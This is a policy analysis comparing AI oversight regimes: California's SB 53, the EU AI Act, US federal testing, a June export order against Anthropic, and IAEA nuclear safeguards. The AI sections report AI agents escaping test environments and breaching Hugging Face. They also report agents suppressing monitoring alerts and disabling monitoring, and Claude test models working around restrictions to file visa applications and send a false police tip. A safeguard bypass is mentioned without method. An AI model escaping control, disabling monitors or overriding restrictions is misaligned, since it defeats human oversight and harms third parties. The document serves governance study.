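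On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or under evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). By such incidents, the company meant conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose the third party's confidential information.

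This wording would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, including a failed attempt. It would do less about incidents confined to the developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents had also compromised part of the company's research systems, which would not count because no third party was involved. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls. The emphasis on models in training is also slightly misplaced, since the present definition of an incident does not require the model to have been released. In July, the requirement of death, injury or enormous damage seems to have mattered more than the model's stage of development.

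In July, Wiener still called SB 53 strong, though unfinished. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and on 3 September he joined Bores and other lawmakers in calling for slower AI development at frontier companies, though not a complete pause.

It is hard to know whether SB 1047 would have helped. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that it would have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take extra measures against loss of control. An annual audit could easily have missed the previously unknown software flaw that let the agents out. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and an auditor who examined how the company followed up such warnings would have had a better chance of finding the problem. Two members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, have said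 that they don't regret opposing it. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

### The Midas Project's complaint and California's lawsuit

In September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments for its newest models, although the company had committed to publishing such assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

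If the accusation is correct, this is the kind of breach that SB 53 handles best. An outsider can detect it without access to the company, because both the promise and the absence of the document are public. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or to publish a required summary, is liable to a penalty. The Midas Project can't bring that case itself and must rely on the Attorney General to do so.

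California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two broad laws that long predate frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares.

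Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were strictly controlled while it tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew or should have known was flawed. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

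The fines available are small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and there are two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the calculation would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A court could count many more violations, for instance by counting misled customers. The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, and SB 53 provides for neither remedy.

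OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and to its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with the Attorney General. The objection to being singled out has some force, given what Anthropic and Meta disclosed, but it answers the charge of running dangerous tests better than the charge of misleading people about them. The case is less than three weeks old, and the allegations have not been proved.

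One fact that Bonta relies on may also bear on SB 53. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened in ordinary use, so the exception for tests would not apply. Whether it was a critical safety incident would then depend on whether the agents used deception and whether catastrophic risk materially increased, and the Act gives no measure of "materially".

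### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. If training compute for frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise from the EU threshold to California's in about 17 months. The Act has no revenue test. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

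A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which is close to a declaration. The imaginary company knew in February that its March run would use 23 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, officials there would know about the run at roughly the time it began, but California's officials would not.

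The Act then requires the developer to test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. Signatories write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the market and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

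Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

The Code also puts figures on "without undue delay". The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

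| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Cybersecurity breaches have their own category, so a signatory would find it harder to argue that an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face was not reportable. It might still have an argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and at least one of the models in the July test was unreleased. But OpenAI's account does not describe GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, as unreleased.

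The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

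The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, a short time for a dispute to lead to a fine, let alone a judgment, so although these powers are stronger as written than California's, they have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

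| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is watched? | Published frameworks, risk summaries and a narrow class of incidents | Models above 10^25 FLOP, their documentation and a wider class of incidents |
| Who checks? | The developer, with state officials reading what it sends | The developer, with the AI Office able to evaluate the model |
| Who sees the findings? | The public sees frameworks and release reports, while incident reports stay with officials | Mainly the AI Office |
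| Who can order a stop? | Nobody under this Act, though a court may under other laws | The Commission |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What "trust but verify" verifies

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that an early law may lock in the wrong rules, while a late one may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws.

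California can verify some claims much more easily than others. Anybody can check that a framework exists and covers the ten subjects. It is harder to establish whether the company follows it, unless a breach is visible from outside, as in the Midas Project's complaint, or an employee comes forward. It is harder still to check whether a risk assessment is correct, because the Office of Emergency Services receives the company's own summary, and SB 53 doesn't entitle it to the full assessment or to the model.

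The California Attorney General can demand more once he has opened an investigation. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to the Attorney General, the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. The figure of more than 80 losses of control nevertheless came from this investigation, not from a report under SB 53.

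The law's defenders have a point. Published promises give prosecutors something to hold a company to, and the lawsuit depends heavily on what OpenAI had told the public about its testing. SB 53 also makes it an offence to mislead people about catastrophic risk, which should make companies more careful about what they promise but may also make their promises vaguer.

Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers regard the law as a first step. They conclude that California needs to expand its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves suggest that the companies and the state recruit from the same small group of experts. They don't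 make the conclusions wrong, and two of the three conclusions call for more scrutiny of the companies.

Better incident reporting looks like the easiest of the three recommendations to carry out. Eighty incidents from one of the largest developers is a manageable number, and the Office could ask for a short notice first and details only where it wanted them. Both points weaken the objection that a wider definition would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. The Office's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due in January 2027, will leave out the Hugging Face intrusion if the Office keeps its present reading of the law.

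## Government testing of AI models and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

California relies on what developers write about their own models. The US federal government tests some of those models itself, but only when the developer agrees. In June 2026 it also used emergency powers against Anthropic, ten days after President Trump signed an order that kept testing voluntary.

### What the federal testers do

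The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

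NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements under which CAISI evaluates models before public release and can assess them again afterward. CAISI focuses on abilities that matter for national security, such as help with cyberattacks. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which reveal what the model could do if a user got around the ordinary version's refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings.

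By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It announced the number but not the results. It has published some work, including a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it shares its pre-release findings on American models mainly with the developer and other officials. This keeps details of a model's hacking abilities from attackers, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer ignored a warning.

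CAISI cannot demand a model, require a fix or delay a release. Suppose the imaginary company invited it in after the June test on biological weapons. The evaluators might confirm the result and recommend stronger safeguards, but the company could still release the model unchanged in September. It could also decline to invite them. Voluntary access can give evaluators more help, because a willing developer may lend its engineers and explain how the model works, while an unwilling one might hand over only what the law required. But a developer has less reason to volunteer if it has more to hide.

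### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. Officials also had to design a framework that lets developers ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

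The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so the imaginary company's result on biological weapons would not count towards it. Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency treats all companies alike.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless called the framework voluntary only in form, citing its classified benchmarks and government-managed review period. A developer may also hesitate to refuse a request from officials who have other powers over it.

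### Testing in Britain and China

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, works much like CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch in June. The institute publishes research and free testing software that other evaluators can use. British law does not require developers to submit their models, and the institute can't stop a release.

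China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it releases a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials can therefore keep a service off the market, which neither CAISI nor the British institute can do. But the assessment deals largely with the content a service produces, including political content. The Measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the imaginary company could use its model in-house all summer without filing anything.

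### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so it was very important that Fable 5's safeguards worked. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it, though the system was voluntary and such an approval had no legal force.

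Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, then found a way past some of the safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, and a 24-hour scramble followed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required an individual licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was (wording reproduced in News Times, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

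The letter didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, so guessing which customers were American would have been reckless.

An order based on nationality was also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. Export law let Lutnick act that evening, but it is designed to keep technology from foreigners, and anyone could exploit the reported weakness.

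The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that safeguards were in place "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5 (Reddie (2026)). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first, presumably because officials could approve its users by name. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

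The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses of those safeguards promptly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments did not become legal duties for other developers.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

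Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has used such letters fairly regularly against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

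Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was the power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process required for such controls. Their twelve questions, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also covered the evidence for the order and the criteria for lifting it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

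The other ground was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis, but they found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

Both grounds also depend on whether access to a model is an export. A customer who uses a hosted model sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer, while the weights stay on those servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau published opinions that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the Bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the Bureau lacks this authority now.

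The government could answer that export controls exist to deny adversaries a capability, and that a foreign intelligence service can get much of a model's usefulness by asking it questions. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it is less convincing as a reading of the existing law, given what the Bureau had told companies for years.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the June order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, which left no order to vacate. Courts usually dismiss such cases as moot, although they sometimes continue if the government could easily repeat its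 conduct. No court is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department could issue a similar one again.

### The government's reasons and the suspicion of retaliation

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, and Anthropic says it contained no specific details of the security concern. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). This explains little, so outsiders have to reconstruct most of the government's case.

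The case for the order is reasonable. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, with safeguards blocking access to its rare hacking abilities, and Amazon had told the government that it could get past those safeguards. If Amazon had found a way to use the full abilities of Mythos 5, even a week's delay could have done serious damage, whereas officials could reverse a mistaken suspension. They also had reason not to publish details that might teach others the technique.

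Anthropic disputed how much the technique helped attackers. It found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. If this is right, the order withheld from foreigners something they could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government has not published evidence contradicting the results, even though it had its own testers in the same department as the officials who issued the order.

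Critics suspected another motive because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record justifying these measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

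In that 27 August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). But in a separate case in Washington, a divided appeals court panel held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

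Neither case settles why Lutnick acted in June. Judge Lin's finding makes retaliation more plausible, and so does the fact that Anthropic is the only company known to have received such a letter. But the order followed a specific report from another company, and Lutnick lifted it once Anthropic had fixed the reported problem. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic's models. However, that was a request made before GPT-5.6 launched, while Anthropic received an order after its model was already out.

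Rasser, who favours a statutory review agency, thinks the case for a better process holds whatever the motive was. He objects that, even if the technical case was sound, the government took one company's word over another's without a trusted way to check it. He regards this as a form of regulatory capture because unvalidated private claims determined a public decision.

### The Super Intelligence Force

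On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and set up a working group on the voluntary White House accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

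Its first case had come from Anthropic, which reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. One test model had submitted visa applications. In July, another had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked the tip as spam. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

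The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But no federal rule had specified which events Anthropic had to report or how quickly. CAISI could have examined every model before its launch without learning of the false tip or the delay, because both occurred in the developer's own operations, as the Hugging Face intrusion did.

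Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, is in charge of building a reporting system for AI companies. It is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. A company could reasonably fear that an honest report would be used against it, particularly if the rules for using the information remain unwritten. In June, a report of a bypass led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day, and Michael had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the Pentagon dispute.

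### What tests and emergency powers leave out

The two federal tools give very different answers to the five questions.

| Question | CAISI testing | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| What is watched? | Security-related abilities of models that developers submit | Foreign access to two named models |
| Who checks? | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Anthropic, with the Commerce Department deciding on licences |
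| Who sees the findings? | The developer and officials | Officials and, after the order, Anthropic |
| Who can order a stop? | Nobody | The Commerce Department |
| What does a breach cost? | No legal penalty | Up to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison |

CAISI has the expertise to judge whether a bypass is serious, but it has no authority over companies. The export officials had broad power to compel Anthropic, and the law they acted under did not require them to consult CAISI first. A state could remove much of this problem by requiring an expert assessment before an emergency order, or within a few days after it if the danger is too urgent to wait.

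The assessors would also need a standard. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low at least on added ability. But officials would have to do the scoring themselves, because otherwise the companies would be judging how serious their own failures were.

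A standard is of limited use if the only penalty is a shutdown. The eventual solution in June was a better filter, which Anthropic built in about two weeks. The Commerce Department could only withhold permission until it was satisfied, because it could not order the filter directly. With more remedies, officials might have required the filter by a deadline, or blocked only the affected cybersecurity functions while Anthropic worked on it.

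Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company may like such a process less when it loses. A slow process would be dangerous in an emergency, but officials can act first and give their reasons soon afterwards. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", whereas a statute could make a suspension lapse after, say, ten days unless officials had given written reasons and heard the company's reply.

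## International inspection of nuclear material

When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, officials had no agreed scale for judging how dangerous the reported bypass was. Nuclear inspectors have an agreed scale based on kilograms of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has operated from Vienna since 1957, measures uranium and plutonium in civilian plants and compares the results with governments' declarations. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have this work in mind. Inspection was the second choice after removing the dangerous plants from national control altogether, which governments discussed in 1946.

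### Why governments settled for inspection

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to about 4% for power stations and can raise it much further for bombs. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and reprocessing plants dissolve the spent fuel to extract it. Both kinds of plant can therefore supply either power stations or bombs.

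In March 1946, a group led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone could not stop countries from using enrichment plants to make weapons. Inspectors at a national enrichment plant would always have to guess what its owner intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

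In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a modified version of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's plan for international control of atomic energy. The Baruch Plan added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while only the United States had the bomb, while the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the others. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the Baruch Plan's main ideas in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted them.

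The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets states keep their own nuclear plants. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being but must negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

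This bargain was unequal. Japan and several European countries objected in 1967 to inspections of non-nuclear-weapon states alone, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The United States eventually opened some of its civilian plants to the IAEA too. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the objectors also worried that inspections would interfere with their industries or give the weapon states a commercial advantage. The inspection rules reflect these worries and restrict the inspectors almost as carefully as they restrict the states.

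### Declaration, inspection and referral

The IAEA calls its system of checks "safeguards". Most states accept them through an agreement based on INFCIRC/153, the model in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972).

The state, not the company that runs a plant, answers to the IAEA, and it must keep a national system of accounts for nuclear material. It must first declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports changes in its stocks for each month in which they occur. It must also describe a new plant before any nuclear material goes in, so that inspectors can plan their measurements. These procedures do not cover mines or ore processing.

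Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator also periodically measures everything inside. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements, check the instruments and obtain duplicate samples.

On a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed beforehand. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, though they can make some visits unannounced. A state can reject individual inspectors, but if it does so repeatedly and obstructs the work, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors.

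The model even limits the inspectors' time. An ordinary reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a large plutonium plant, the limit rises with the square root of the amount it handles in kilograms. A plant that processes 7,200 kg a year could receive:

30 × √7,200 ≈ 2,500 inspector-days a year

That is equivalent to about seven inspectors working every day of the year. By comparison, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion spent 18 person-days at OpenAI.

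If the IAEA thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may include places outside the agreed points. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to access. When they disagree, the IAEA's Board can call on the state to act without delay if it decides that the matter is essential and urgent.

The Board can also report a state to the UN Security Council if the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no material has been diverted to build a bomb. The Board does not have to prove that anyone is building one. This low standard makes sense, because a state that keeps inspectors out would otherwise benefit from the lack of evidence.

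### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how much missing nuclear material is cause for concern. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The quantity allows for losses during manufacture, so it isn't the smallest amount that could explode.

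The IAEA also needs to detect a loss early enough for governments to respond. Its timeliness goals depend roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks, or 7 to 10 days if already metal | 1 month |
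| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks, or 7 to 10 days if already metal | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the IAEA could meet its one-month detection goal and still be late, because a state could make the weapon parts in less time. The estimates leave out transport and final assembly, and they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, so governments would probably have somewhat longer than the table suggests, though still not long.

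### Finding missing plutonium by arithmetic

Material accountancy works much like a stock check in a warehouse:

unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,200 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,150 kg and ends the year with 530 kg.

500 + 7,200 − 7,150 − 530 = 20 kg

A discrepancy of twenty kilograms in a plant's plutonium accounts is two and a half significant quantities, but it may not mean that any plutonium was diverted. The plant can't count plutonium as separate items because workers handle it as liquids and powders. Some of it sticks to the equipment, some leaves in waste, and every measurement has a small error.

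The 7,200 kg corresponds to a plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year containing 0.9% plutonium. If the overall measurement error is 1%, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is:

7,200 kg × 1% = 72 kg

72 kg × 3.3 ≈ 238 kg

238 kg ÷ 8 kg ≈ 30 significant quantities

The factor of 3.3 comes from two requirements. Inspectors want to avoid accusing honest operators, so they set the alarm at a level that measurement error alone would exceed only 5% of the time. That level is 1.645 times the standard error, or about 118 kg. They also want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, which requires the true loss to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors, for a total of 3.29.

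At the same alarm level, a thief who took exactly one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than an honest operator. Halving the alarm level would raise the chance of detection to about 24%, but would also cause a false alarm about one year in five.

Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made much the same calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho plant in Japan and got a threshold of 246 kg. The IAEA acknowledged at the time that it could not meet its own goal at such plants and used a looser one, which it later dropped. Better instruments can lower the threshold only to a limited extent. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) cites a former head of the Rokkasho safeguards project, who puts the achievable error at 0.7% to 0.8%. Even at 0.7%, the threshold would be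 about 166 kg.

More frequent checks are more promising. In one week the plant would process only 138 kg, and the same calculation gives a threshold of less than 5 kg. However, a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave no time for processing. Operators therefore try to estimate the plutonium in tanks and pipes while the plant is running. One such system at Rokkasho had an error of 6%, which cancels much of the benefit of the shorter interval.

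These problems arose at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, where about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it had probably stuck inside the sealed boxes where workers handled the powder, but the instruments that measured it there had an error of about 15%. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator refused until an American advocacy group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. The operator spent $100 million and had brought the figure below 10 kg by November 1996, whereas the goal is to detect a loss of such material within one month.

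At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building for about eight months before anyone noticed. Nothing was stolen, and the first clue came from the plant's material accounts, not its safety detectors. But neither the operator's accountants nor the European inspectors responsible for Thorp came close to meeting the one-month goal for detecting the loss, although the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as "fully operational".

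Kuperman and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't allow more such plants until inspectors can meet their goals. They are critics of the plutonium industry, but their argument rests largely on measurements that operators and inspectors have published. Their argument applies mainly to the few plants that process plutonium in bulk. At an ordinary reactor, the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that inspectors can count.

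### What seals and cameras add

The IAEA's other main method is containment and surveillance. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and tanks, and cameras record activity around spent-fuel pools and other places where material moves. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again, and they have evidence that doesn't depend on the 1% measurement error.

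The figure of 30 significant quantities is less alarming than it seems, because a state that wanted to hide a theft within the measurement error would still have to get the plutonium out. Early in reprocessing, the liquid may contain only about 2 grams of plutonium per litre, so stealing 8 kg would mean removing 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive solution through walls built to contain it. Later, the plutonium is purer and far easier to carry, but operators and inspectors watch it more closely.

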